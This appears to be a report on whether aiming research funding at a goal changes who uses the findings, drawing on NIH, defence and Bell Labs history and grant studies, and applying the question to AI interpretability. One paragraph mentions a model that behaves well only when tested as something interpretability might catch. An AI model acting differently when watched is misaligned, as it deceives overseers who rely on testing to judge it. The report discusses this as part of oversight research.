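# Does aiming research at a goal change who uses its findings? Evidence from the NIH, DARPA and Bell Labs, and what it means for AI interpretability

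## What does it mean to aim research, and for its findings to land somewhere?

During the Second World War, the US government paid universities and drug companies to turn penicillin from a laboratory finding into a mass-produced medicine, because it wanted to save wounded soldiers. The drug reached those soldiers, and after the war doctors gave it to civilians too. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat (2022) describe the whole wartime research effort as having both helped to win the war and transformed civilian life.

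Funders usually pay for research because they want something from it, such as a treatment, a weapon or a better telephone. The research gives them knowledge, which other people can reuse. Scholars and politicians have argued for about eighty years over how far a funder's goal determines who uses that knowledge, and for what. Much of the evidence comes from three American institutions: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research; the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military; and Bell Labs, once the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. People who fund research into how AI systems work, in the hope of making those systems safe, now face the same question.

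A *spillover* is the use of a research finding by people or for purposes other than those the funder was paying for. *Mission-oriented research* is research funded to reach a stated practical goal, whether or not the work itself is basic. In *curiosity-driven research*, researchers choose their questions for scientific interest. *Targeting* is any step by which a funder ties money to a goal, from a broad mission ("reduce deaths from cancer") to a detailed specification of a device.

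Some economists draw finer distinctions. In *The Public Research System and the Issue of Directionality*, Foray reserves "mission" for large programmes like the Apollo moon landings, with a central command and a single buyer, and uses "directionality" for policies that change researchers' incentives but leave them free to choose their own work. Both count as targeting in this report. Foray also points out that the managers of a classic mission judge it by whether it hit its target and treat spillovers as secondary, which may be one reason good counts of spillovers are hard to find.

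### Aimed research can still be basic

Donald Stokes, a political scientist, spent much of the 1990s arguing against the assumption that mission-oriented research is always applied research, and that basic research is driven only by curiosity, with nobody asking for results. *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) makes his argument most fully. His 1994 lecture, printed in CSPO's *Science The Endless Frontier 1945-1995*, gives a shorter version.

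Stokes places Louis Pasteur at both ends of the line from basic to applied research. Pasteur wanted to understand microbes at the most fundamental level, but he also wanted to stop wine and vinegar from spoiling and silkworms from dying. Stokes therefore replaces the line with two yes-or-no questions: is the work a search for fundamental understanding, and is it inspired by considerations of use? For Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom, only the first answer is yes, and for Thomas Edison's rush to develop a commercial electric light, only the second is. Both are yes for Pasteur, and Stokes calls this combination "Pasteur's quadrant".

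Some research also falls in the fourth box, where both answers are no. Klahr (2019), in *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant*, quotes Stokes's example, the systematic records of species and markings used to make a field guide to birds. Klahr also complains, with some justification, that readers keep treating Pasteur's box as the best one, a ranking Stokes never made.

Research can have a practical goal and still be basic. A health agency whose mission is to cure a disease may spend most of its money studying how cells divide. But Foss, in *Grand Challenges, Pasteur's Quadrant, and the Knowledge Problem*, cautions that the quadrant describes what motivates scientists. Practical problems can inspire great discoveries, but that doesn't mean a ministry can pick the problems that will. This caution seems right. The discoveries may also be used for something other than the problem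 that inspired them. Pasteur's work for winemakers and silk growers helped to found a science whose largest uses have been in human medicine.

### Bush against Kilgore

The dispute over targeting research took its lasting form in Washington in the 1940s. Harley Kilgore, a Democratic senator from West Virginia, admitted he knew nothing about science, but wartime hearings had persuaded him that it was important. Kevles writes in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science* that Kilgore wanted the government to plan peacetime research around social purposes such as helping small businesses, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. According to the National Science Foundation's own history, his proposed agency would have supported both applied and basic research, included the social sciences, and answered to political authority.

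Vannevar Bush thought this was a mistake. He was an electrical engineer who ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the wartime body behind radar and the penicillin programme. According to *NSF and postwar US science* (Blevins, 2020), Bush sent Kilgore a twelve-page letter objecting to a 1943 bill. He later arranged for another senator to introduce a rival bill without telling Kilgore, who felt double-crossed.

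Bush (1945) made the case against targeting in *Science the Endless Frontier*, the report that went with the rival bill. He argued that discoveries important to medicine often come from "remote and unexpected sources". In his account, the medical advances of the war had been possible only because scientists in many fields had already built up a stock of basic findings. He thought progress on heart disease, kidney disease and cancer would probably also come from fundamental discoveries in unrelated subjects, perhaps to the surprise of the people who made them. If that is true, a funder who wants to cure cancer would do better to support medicine and its underlying sciences broadly, and let researchers choose their own subjects, than to pay only for cancer research.

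Bush was less hostile to directing research than this suggests. He credited government coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in a fraction of the usual time, and recommended it for developing drugs after their discovery. He also observed that almost all government science has practical objectives, yet commonly involves long, fundamental investigation. Stokes made a similar point half a century later.

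In 1950 Congress created the National Science Foundation as a compromise between Kilgore and Bush. By then, Blevins notes, the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission accounted for 90% of the federal research budget. In medicine, Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes how the NIH had taken over 46 leftover wartime contracts and built a grants programme on them. The programme's first head, Cassius Van Slyke, promised scientists freedom from federal direction and wrote that the bypaths of an investigation often lead to more important findings than the main road. Meanwhile, Congress kept adding institutes named after diseases. The NIH ended up with goals like Kilgore's and grants something like Bush's, and people have been fighting over the mixture ever since. *Mission Lost* (2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accuses the NIH of abandoning research on specific health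 outcomes for a model of basic research that it says does not work. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) calls whether research funding can be targeted one of the central unresolved questions of science policy.

The debate has stayed unresolved partly because each side argued from examples. Foss objects that advocates of missions cite the successes but leave out the failures and what the same money would have produced elsewhere. The same objection applies to Bush's point about discoveries coming from remote and unexpected sources. Sampat and Yaqub rightly call serendipity, the idea that research in one area often leads to advances in another, "a hypothesis, not a fact".

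### Four links between a goal and a use

"Does aiming work?" is too coarse a question to test, because aiming can succeed at one stage between funding and use and fail at the next. The four stages are the funder's goal, the topics researchers choose, what they find, and who uses the findings and for what.

Setting a goal may not change what researchers study. Foss warns that programmes built on grand challenges reward "rhetorical alignment", which means that scientists can describe their existing work in the funder's vocabulary and carry on. Researchers who do switch topics lose time and expertise, which Foray calls directional adjustment costs.

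Research can also stay on its intended topic and still produce a finding about something else. While working on the light bulb, Edison heated a filament in a vacuum and noticed what is now called the Edison effect. He recorded it in a notebook and went back to lighting. Stokes, repeating a remark by the historian Nathan Rosenberg, says Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for the electron if he had followed it up.

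Funders have the least control over the last step, from the content of findings to their use. Irving Langmuir studied the surfaces of electronic components that General Electric manufactured. His results helped the company get patents that protected its market for years, but they were also a fundamental advance in physical chemistry, available to any chemist. With penicillin, the topic and the findings were exactly what the government had ordered, but the uses went far beyond treating soldiers.

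Small losses at each step can add up to a large one. Suppose 80% of funded projects take up the goal's topic, 70% of those produce findings about it, and 70% of the uses of those findings serve the goal. If every project produces the same number of findings and uses, only about 39% of all uses serve the goal by this direct route, even though most of the work stays on target at each step. The total may be higher, since some of the work that strayed may still end up serving the goal. Most studies measure only one step, so a study showing that targeted grants change what scientists work on doesn't show who uses the results.

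### On-target share, baseline share and lift

Is 39% bad? On its own the number cannot tell anyone, and three definitions help. The *on-target share* is the fraction of all uses of a body of research that serve the goal its funder had. The *baseline share* is the fraction of uses that would have served the same goal if nobody had aimed the research at it. *Lift* is the first divided by the second:

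lift = on-target share ÷ baseline share

Suppose a charity funds research on malaria, and 40% of the uses of its results, traced for instance through patents that cite its papers, concern malaria. In comparable research on parasites that nobody aimed at malaria, only 10% of the uses do. The lift is 40% divided by 10%, or 4, so aiming made a use four times as likely to serve the goal, even though most uses still fell outside it. A lift of 1 would mean that aiming made no difference, and a lift below 1 would mean that it made such uses less likely.

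Lift is limited because no share can exceed 100%. If the goal is as broad as "health" and 80% of uses would have served health anyway, lift cannot exceed 1.25, however well the funder aims. Comparing the lift of narrow and broad programmes is therefore risky.

The baseline is hard to establish because it describes something that did not happen. Foray, following other economists, notes that big missions have "no obvious counterfactual". Researchers can estimate the baseline from similar work that had no such goal, or from a natural experiment, in which a rule, reform or accident assigns funding almost at random. Often they do neither and report only a share, without a baseline.

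Measured against a baseline, Bush and Kilgore contradict each other less than they seemed to. Imagine 1,000 findings, of which 100 come from research aimed at cancer and 900 from other research. Thirty of the cancer research findings prove useful against cancer, as do 70 of the others. Bush is then right that most advances against cancer (70 out of 100) came from other research. But a finding from cancer research had a 30% chance of helping with cancer, compared with about 8% for any other finding. That is a lift of nearly 4, so Kilgore could say that aiming works. Bush was tracing a cure back to its sources. A funder deciding where to put the next grant needs to know how likely research is to lead to a particular use, and Bush's kind of evidence doesn't settle that.

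Lift also says nothing about how much use there is. Here are four invented programmes that cost the same:

| Programme | All uses | On target | Off target | On-target share | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not aimed | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 1 |
| Aimed, same output | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% | 4 |
| Aimed, low output | 20 | 8 | 12 | 40% | 4 |
| Aimed, high output | 250 | 100 | 150 | 40% | 4 |

All three aimed programmes have the same lift. The low-output programme serves its goal less often than unaimed research does (8 uses against 10), which is roughly what Bush feared would happen if governments told scientists what to study. The high-output programme serves its goal ten times as often, and also has more off-target uses than the unaimed research. Changing the share of uses that serve the goal is a separate effect from changing the total number of uses, and a funder may care about either.

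In medicine, an off-target use is usually a bonus, as when cancer research also helps people with diabetes. In AI, it may be harmful. Developers train an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody writes down the procedure it follows. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. *Alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. *Capabilities* are what a system can do, and the term also covers research meant to increase them. Some funders pay for interpretability because it might let people check a model's alignment, for example by catching a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Engineers might use the same understanding to make the next model stronger or cheaper. A funder who believes that capabilities are already outpacing alignment has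 to count that against the programme. Suppose the high-output programme in the table were interpretability research, and all 150 of its off-target uses went to capabilities. If each of those did more than two-thirds as much harm as a safety use did good, the funder would have done better not to fund the programme, even with a lift of 4.

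## How can anyone tell where a finding ended up?

Calculating an on-target share requires a count of the uses of research, and nobody keeps one. Scientists seldom learn how their published results are used, and the engineers who rely on a result may not know who funded it. Researchers have tried to trace the connection in two ways. *Backward tracing* starts from a useful product, such as a missile or a surgical operation, and looks for the research behind it. *Forward tracing* starts from a grant and looks for the products that used its findings.

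Bush was informally tracing backwards when he credited wartime medicine to older discoveries. In the 1960s, two US government agencies traced backwards using teams, definitions and counts, and reached opposite conclusions.

### Twenty weapons, traced back to 1945

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology. In 1965 it ordered a study of what it had got for the money. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the results.

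Teams of military and civilian engineers studied 20 recent weapons systems and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, naval mines and a cargo aircraft. They compared each one with an older system that did roughly the same job and listed what was technically new. They then traced each novelty back to "events", the points at which somebody had an idea and first showed that it could work. The teams had about three months per system, looked no further back than 1945, and documented 710 events.

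In 61% of the events, the people doing the work were trying to meet the needs of a specific system. The Pentagon took this as evidence that knowledge gets used faster when a definite problem prompts the research.

It also compared its result with a rough baseline, which few later studies did. Industry and other federal agencies had spent about $6 billion in the same fields, so if every dollar had produced the same amount of useful knowledge, about 60% of what went into the weapons would have come from defence funding. The actual figure was 95%, including research that defence contractors paid for out of their earlier earnings. Defence money directly paid for about 85%, which is still more than three times as much weapons knowledge per dollar as other money produced.

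Part of this seemingly strong result for targeting is close to circular. About 41% of the events behind the Lance missile, and 60% of those behind the Minuteman II, happened after development of the missile had begun. When engineers solve a missile's problems on that missile's budget, they will naturally use what they learn in building it. The comparison also leaves out any defence research that was never used in a weapon.

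### Five inventions, traced back to the 1850s

An early summary of Hindsight came out in 1966 and worried university scientists. The National Science Foundation, which mostly funded research without a practical mission, commissioned a reply from a research institute in Chicago. The reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), covers five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in early computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique).

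The TRACES teams had no cut-off date. They followed ferrites from crystal chemistry in 1895, through work on telecommunications, ceramics and magnetism in several countries, to a burst of discoveries in the 1930s and the first commercial use in computers in the early 1950s, according to a 2019 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine that compares the two studies. Across the five innovations, about 70% of the events were "nonmission" research, meaning work done to understand something, without special regard for its application. This research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

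Martin (2013) counts Hindsight as evidence that demand pulls innovation and TRACES as evidence that science pushes it. Martin also points to the most obvious difference between the two studies, Hindsight's arbitrary 20-year cut-off.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much a search's cut-off date matters. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 70% of the nonmission events in TRACES had already happened 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Suppose 70 of 100 events are nonmission and the other 30 are all mission-oriented. A search that goes back only 20 years would find about 21 nonmission and 19 mission-oriented events, so the nonmission share would fall from 70% to 53%.

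That is a large drop, but it does not close the gap with Hindsight. Martin puts the share of Hindsight events directed at a defence need at 95% (the same number as the funding share, though it measures something else). Something other than the cut-off must explain the rest of the gap, most likely the choice of starting product. Hindsight began with improved versions of existing weapons and counted only what was new since the last version, so it left out any science the two versions shared. TRACES began with new kinds of civilian product, which had no earlier version to subtract. TRACES also stopped counting at innovation, whereas Hindsight continued through the engineering of the finished system, when most of the work is bound to be practical.

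The labels were also loose, because each TRACES team classified its own events without a detailed common scheme. A good deal of research could have been given either label. For example, the Hindsight teams found that most of the research behind transistors and inertial guidance was independent of any particular weapon, but that the people directing it knew the weapons designers' problems very well.

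The dispute continues in Lane's *Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (2023), which sides with the Pentagon and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit it. The 2019 comparison also defends the 20-year window, on the ground that Hindsight's teams found fewer events when they looked back more than five years before a system's development. This defence is weak because the teams depended on people searching old files and their own memories, which would make older events harder to find. In Hindsight's data, basic research on an assigned problem also took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 or more. A search that begins in 1945 and ends with the weapons of the early 1960s will miss much of the slower research.

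Neither study weighted its events. The invention of the transistor was one of the few basic-science events in Hindsight, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out, and it counted the same as any other.

### Letting doctors choose the starting point

Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps, two American medical researchers, disliked Hindsight, but they also complained that the scientists who replied to it in defence of basic research kept analysing cases they had picked themselves. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery* describes their remedy. They asked physicians and surgeons to name the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, then worked backwards from the top ten.

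Open-heart surgery headed almost every list. It depends on a machine that pumps blood and adds oxygen while the surgeon works on a still heart. The surgeon John Gibbon spent many years developing one, which was clearly mission-oriented research. But the machine was useless if the blood clotted, and Gibbon began work in 1934, the year that pure heparin became available. Heparin, an anticoagulant, had come out of a basic study of clotting. Surgeons also needed blood groups, plastics, X-rays and the electrocardiogram, whose history Comroe and Dripps trace to Benjamin Franklin's experiments with lightning.

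Comroe and Dripps published their full results in the journal *Science* in 1976. *From Bedside to Bench* (Grant, Green and Mason, 2003) describes the design. With help from consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 137 bodies of knowledge that the ten advances had needed, examined about 4,000 articles, and chose 529 as key. In 41% of these, the authors had shown no interest in any clinical problem. Basic research, which Comroe and Dripps defined as trying to find the mechanism behind an effect, made up 62% of the entries.

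The 62% combines 37% that was basic with no clinical interest and 25% that was both basic and clinical, like Pasteur's work. It therefore isn't evidence against targeting, though people often quote it that way. Apart from the 41% with no clinical interest, the key articles all counted as clinically motivated (59%), though a brief mention of a clinical problem was enough. The share with no clinical interest also varied widely between medical advances, and was 16% for polio prevention but 56% for new diagnostic methods.

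None of these percentages measures spillovers between medical goals. An article about kidney disease that later helped heart surgeons would count as clinically oriented, even though its authors weren't trying to improve heart surgery.

In 1987 Richard Smith, later the editor of the *British Medical Journal*, called the study unscientific because Comroe and Dripps had not explained how they chose their 40 physicians or how the voting worked. Grant and colleagues then tried to repeat it for the intensive care of newborn babies, but gave up because they could not define an "essential" body of knowledge. A strict definition gave the same bland path for every advance, from discovery through animal trials to patients, while a loose one let in almost anything. For example, doctors began widely giving steroids to mothers before premature births only after somebody combined the results of several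 trials, so under a loose definition the statistical method for combining trials would also count as essential.

They traced citations backwards instead. They took recent articles on five advances, kept the 5% of references that those articles cited most, and repeated the step until they had four generations. After about 17 years, only 2% to 21% of the research was basic. This method also has serious flaws. They classified each article by its journal, and over a third of the articles were in journals with no classification. Grant later called the measure "too crude" in an email published in *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010) by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research.

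The length of the window also matters. For artificial surfactant, a substance that keeps premature babies' lungs from collapsing, 8% of the newest generation of articles were in basic journals, compared with 21% of the oldest. The four generations covered less than 20 years, and the basic share might well have kept rising if the researchers had searched further back.

These studies and Bush's evidence share a weakness that better definitions would not fix. Someone who starts from a weapon or an operation never comes across the findings that were used elsewhere or not at all. Choosing successful products makes this worse. Chait, Lyons and colleagues did this when they revived the Hindsight method between 2004 and 2006 to study a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all in service with the US Army.

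### From a grant to a product

Forward tracing became practical on a large scale once grants, papers and patents were in searchable databases. Medicine has the best records. In an invented example, a heart-disease institute pays for a study of how kidney cells handle salt. The scientists acknowledge the grant in their paper, which links the two. Some years later, a company applies for a patent on a new compound and cites the paper. If the compound becomes an approved drug, the company lists the patent in the Orange Book, a register kept by the US drug regulator, which links the patent to a product. If the drug treats diabetes, a researcher following the chain would record one off-target use for the heart institute.

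The middle link is the *patent-to-paper citation*. Tracing these citations connects far more research to patents than searching for the scientists' own patents would. Sampat reports that 8% of NIH grants lead directly to a patent, while 31% produce an article that a private-sector patent cites. Findings can also reach an invention through other papers, even if no patent cites the original. In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones traced these indirect links by counting the citation steps between each paper and the nearest patent.

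A patent can cite earlier work on its front page and in its text. The front page lists work that bears on whether the invention is new. Applicants in the US have a legal duty to disclose such work if they know of it, and the patent examiner can add more, so the inventors may not have used the work cited there. In-text citations appear where the inventors explain how the invention works or how to make it. Sampat, following a 2020 study by Bryan and colleagues, thinks these are probably the better sign that inventors drew on a paper. Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi published a dataset of front-page citations in 2020 and one of in-text citations in 2022, so researchers can now check whether a result depends on which kind they use. Using in-text citations, Azoulay and colleagues found a link to NIH-funded work for 59% of the drugs they studied, all approved between 2000 and 2023.

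### What patents leave out

A patent citation is a dated, public record that links a particular finding to a particular invention. The patent also lists its owner and technical field, which help show who used the finding and for what. But the citation record has large gaps, and they can bias an on-target share in a predictable direction.

Patents most clearly miss work that is kept secret. Armies classify weapons work and companies keep manufacturing methods to themselves, so a trace through patents will tend to find the civilian uses of military research and miss many of the military ones, making the research look less useful to the military than it was. In medicine, a better surgical technique or a warning about diet may save many lives without anyone patenting it. The steroids for premature births were existing drugs, and a patent search would probably show little of how doctors came to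 use them. Sampat adds that the Orange Book mostly covers small-molecule drugs and leaves out biologics, a growing class of medicines made from living cells. Programmers also share or sell a great deal of software without patenting it, which leaves a serious gap for anyone tracing AI research.

Engineers also use skills and knowledge that came from research without citing it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering reported that knowledge passed from scientists to engineers heavily through personal contact. It thought that the major benefits of undirected research included the training scientists and engineers had received in graduate school and the handbooks engineers later consulted. A designer who looks up the strength of an alloy in a handbook has no reason to cite the physicist who first explained it.

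Other records can fill some of the gaps. *Predicting substantive biomedical citations without full text* traces government-funded research to the clinical studies that cite it, which can reveal medical uses that nobody patented. Each kind of record still misses some uses, and Sampat says the citation links need further checking.

### Why a trace does not show that targeting worked

Even with perfect records, a forward trace gives only an on-target share. Forward traces seldom include similar research that wasn't aimed at a goal, so they usually provide no baseline for comparison.

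Funders also pick promising fields. If biologists discover how a certain tumour grows, the government may fund research on it, and drug companies may start work on it for the same reason. Patents would then follow the grants even if the grants had contributed nothing. Sampat describes a 2007 study in which Toole compared NIH spending with drug companies' research in seven areas of medicine between 1981 and 1997. Toole found that the two reinforced each other, but acknowledged that something else could have driven both.

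Natural experiments can separate the effect of a grant from the promise of its field. When the NIH awards fellowships to young scientists, reviewers score the applications and the agency funds those above a line. The applicants just above the line are much like those just below it, so if their careers then diverge, the fellowship is the likely cause. Jacob and Lefgren (2011) compared these two groups and found that the fellowships led to more publications and made people more likely to stay in research. Budgets also vary, so an application that would be rejected one year may be funded in another when the agency has extra money. Economists have used these windfalls to study patents that build on NIH research, and similar chance differences in funding to study Department of Energy grants to small firms.

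Such comparisons usually show the effect of extra money rather than the effect of a goal. If the winners and losers all applied to the same cancer programme, both groups were aiming at cancer. To isolate the effect of targeting, the accident has to change the goal, or how tightly the funder defines it, while the money stays the same. The results also apply mainly to projects near the funding line, and most of these studies still count uses through patents.

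An ideal test of targeting would therefore need all of this:

- a goal that the funder wrote down before anyone knew the results, and narrow enough for a use to miss it;
- similar research with the same money but no such goal, with something close to chance deciding which projects got the goal;
- a forward trace of every project, including the ones that led nowhere, that counts off-target uses as carefully as on-target ones;
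- records of secret, unpatented and informal uses, or at least an estimate of which way their absence tilts the result;
- a wait of 20 to 30 years or more where the research is fundamental;
- the number and importance of the uses as well as their shares, so that a transistor does not count the same as a slightly better fuse.

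## Do targeted grants change what researchers work on?

A funder that wants more research on malaria can pay malaria researchers to do more of it, or pay other scientists to switch. Switching can require new equipment, and a single piece for a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000. Someone who has spent ten years on one family of viruses also has a lot to learn before working on another. Gautheron (2023) found that the difficulty of learning a new subject influenced where physicists moved their effort. Physicists with diverse professional contacts changed direction more, while powerful physicists changed less.

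These are the "directional adjustment costs" that Foray warned about. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, has tried to put a price on them.

### The price of a small move

Most NIH grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves. The agency also issues *requests for applications* (RFAs), one-off competitions in which it sets aside money for a topic it has chosen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses RFAs to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change topics.

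NIH staff told Myers that they use RFAs partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. Congress also asks for research on particular diseases, but the resulting RFAs can be broader than its requests. After the Zika outbreak of 2016, for example, Congress asked for work on that virus, and the RFA that covered a Zika vaccine also invited work on many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

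To measure how far a call is from a scientist's past work, Myers compares the text of the call with the scientist's earlier papers. The algorithm is the one behind the "related articles" feature of PubMed, a database of medical papers. Two texts, a and b, get a high score if they repeatedly use the same rare terms:

similarity(a, b) = the sum, over all terms j, of w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) ÷ √f(j)

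Here f(j) is how often term j appears in the whole literature, and λ(j, x) grows with the number of times text x uses term j. Multiplying the two weights turns √f(j) into f(j). So if "cell" is a hundred times as common as "biofilm", a shared use of "biofilm" adds a hundred times as much to the score as a shared use of "cell", other things equal.

Myers then looks at who applied. The data cover about 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and in an average pair the chance that the scientist applied was about 5 in 10,000. The chance rises with the money on offer and with similarity, so the two effects can be traded against each other:

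distance that a dollar buys = effect of one more dollar on the chance of applying ÷ effect of one more unit of similarity

Suppose an extra $1 million raised a scientist's chance of applying by 2 in 10,000, and one step of similarity raised it by 8 in 10,000. A call one step less similar would then have to offer $4 million more to be equally attractive.

Calls that offer more money attract more applicants. This competition deters some scientists, so scientists overall look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore uses rivals' similarity to the call to predict how many rivals each scientist would expect, and includes that number in the model. This raises the estimated effect of money by roughly 70% to 90%. Even so, in the versions of the model that measure both in standard deviations (a unit of how widely a quantity varies), one standard deviation of similarity affects the chance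 of applying three to nine times as much as one standard deviation of money. The effect of similarity is concentrated among people who are already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity has about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Moving a scientist by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funding, or about $1 million more a year, according to the abstract of an earlier draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). This is a small move. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species, while a typical one would be a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in that species. Getting the scientist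 to choose the typical project over the close one would take about four times the expected funding.

First-year RFA awards were about 9% larger than ordinary grants in the same area of science, and about 22% larger among awards to the same scientist. These premiums are far too small to make RFAs four times as large as ordinary grants, so the NIH should mostly attract scientists who barely have to change what they work on, and it does. Even this small premium may partly compensate scientists for working on unpopular topics, since NIH staff choose areas that scientists have neglected.

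Myers nonetheless ends up fairly favourable to RFAs. The 2018 draft judged the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research to be about equal. The published version concludes that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. A funder could not have identified the more productive group by counting earlier papers, because RFA applicants and other applicants had both published about 17 as first or last author, the positions that usually mark the main contributors in biomedicine. In the years after the decision, RFA applicants published about another 10 such papers each, and the others about 9.

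### In Sweden, rejected applicants moved too

Myers's price comes from decisions to apply. It does not show what people do once they have won or lost.

*Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* (Mancuso and Broström, 2026) examines grant calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research, an independent funder of science, engineering and medicine. The foundation issues two or three themed calls a year, on subjects such as cybersecurity, energy materials and infection biology. The data cover 21 calls between 2011 and 2018, with 1,234 applications and 152 winners.

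For each call, Mancuso and Broström also identified thousands of scientists in Sweden who worked in the same fields and could have applied but didn't. They matched applicants to non-applicants on seniority, sex and publication record, and on how similar their papers had been to the call in each of the previous five years. They measured similarity with an algorithm that learns which words tend to occur together, so two texts can count as similar even if they use different terms. Then they compared how much each group's papers changed over the next five years.

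In the 2023 working paper, Mancuso and Broström give these results, in standard deviations of similarity:

| Comparison | Extra movement towards the call |
|---|---|
| All applicants against matched non-applicants | 0.12 |
| Rejected applicants against matched non-applicants | 0.12 |
| Funded applicants against rejected applicants | −0.02 (not statistically significant) |

Applicants' research moved slightly towards the subject of the call, and winning a grant made no detectable difference. Mancuso and Broström also found that winners did not publish significantly more than rejected applicants. This makes it less likely that winners did the promised work but also hired students and published so much on other subjects that their average similarity to the call fell.

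They think that applying itself changes people. To answer a call, scientists have to read about its topic, come up with a project and find collaborators. If the foundation turns them down, they still have the idea and the contacts, and they may find funding elsewhere. On this view, the more than 1,000 rejected applications were part of what the foundation achieved.

The applicants may also have been moving towards the call's topic already, in which case the call changed nobody. Matching on five years of papers removes any drift that was visible in print. But papers come out long after the work begins, so a scientist who took up cybersecurity six months before the cybersecurity call would look the same as one who had never been interested in it. Applicants whose proposals the foundation sent out for review moved somewhat more than the others. Preparing a more careful application may change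 a scientist more, or the people who wrote the better proposals may already have been further along. Mancuso and Broström say in the published version that they have not definitively separated the two explanations.

A funder would want to know whether applying redirects researchers or whether the applicants were already moving, because a well-publicised call is a cheap way to shift a field only in the first case. In the second, the foundation has paid only to identify people who were already changing direction.

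Mancuso and Broström liken a themed grant to a prize, which rewards people for being well placed, and suggest that funders could relax their efforts to hold winners to the plan. A null result from 152 winners is weak support for that suggestion. If many rejected applicants found other money for the same idea, the comparison was partly between two funded groups and would understate the effect of funding. The result also differs from evidence from the NIH, where, by their account, Myers found that RFA winners shifted further towards the call than unsuccessful applicants, at least for a few years. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the difference may be due to the field or to how each study measured similarity.

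### Why American energy grants seem to work better

In a newer American study, funding does appear to change what scientists work on. Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues (2026), in *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research*, followed scientists who received clean energy grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation. They compared the text of these scientists' papers, and of papers by a matched group of other scientists, with the topic of the grant. After the award, the funded scientists' work became more similar to the grant topic than the matched group's did.

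The shift was largest for the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy (ARPA-E), a part of the Department of Energy modelled on DARPA. ARPA-E funds high-risk energy research that could have large benefits, as Lowry explains in *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation*, and explicitly tries to bring in scientists from outside the field. General calls from the National Science Foundation, which leave the topic more open, produced a smaller shift.

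Much of the difference between this result and the Swedish one comes from the choice of comparison group. Popp and colleagues compare funded scientists with similar scientists outside the programme. Mancuso and Broström compare winners with people who applied and lost, and find no effect. The Swedish winners moved about as far as the rejected applicants, so comparing the winners with matched outsiders would have shown a shift of around 0.1 standard deviations in Sweden too. Someone who saw only that comparison could easily have attributed the shift to the funding.

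The two studies also measure movement towards different things. The Swedish study uses the text of the call, which is broad and the same for everyone, while the American study uses the topic of the grant. A scientist who carries out a funded project will naturally publish papers that resemble it, even if the project only loosely fitted what the agency had asked for.

The ranking of the programmes is harder to dismiss, because Popp and colleagues measured ARPA-E and the general calls in the same way. But it may partly reflect where the grantees started. Someone who has always worked on solar cells, and who wins a general grant to continue, can hardly move closer to the topic. ARPA-E looks for outsiders, who can move much closer, and some of them may already have been looking for a way into energy research. ARPA-E would still have succeeded if they could not have made the move without its money.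 Comparing its winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to show whether they would have moved anyway.

Brady, Traag and colleagues are running a larger comparison, described in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. It covers 100 targeted programmes in Switzerland, Norway and Denmark, with more than 10,000 grants, and uses over 80,000 untargeted grants to estimate how much scientists' topics change without targeted funding. In 2025 they reported that targeted funding aligned closely with what scientists published. They have not yet reported how this compares with the untargeted grants, so the alignment could simply mean that the programmes chose people who already worked on the right topics.

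### When the grant ends

When grants do change what researchers work on, the effect often wears off. In Mancuso and Broström's account of the NIH data, the extra similarity of RFA winners fades within about five years. ACSH, summarising Myers's draft, reports that many researchers went back to their main interests when the award ended.

Madsen and Nielsen found something similar in British data on about 10,000 grant holders in physics, engineering and bioscience. According to their own summary on Knowledge Pixels, scientists with grants tied to a theme changed their interests slightly more than comparable scientists with open grants, but both groups tended to return to their original interests once the funding ran out. In Sweden, by contrast, the applicants' shift levelled off after about three years and had not reversed by year five. This would fit with applicants having chosen the new direction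 themselves, either before the call or because of it.

A temporary move can still be worth paying for, because a researcher's malaria papers remain available after they go back to studying yeast. But basic research on a hard problem may take decades to reach a use, as the tracing studies of the 1960s found, and a four-year move gives researchers little time to get good at the subject.

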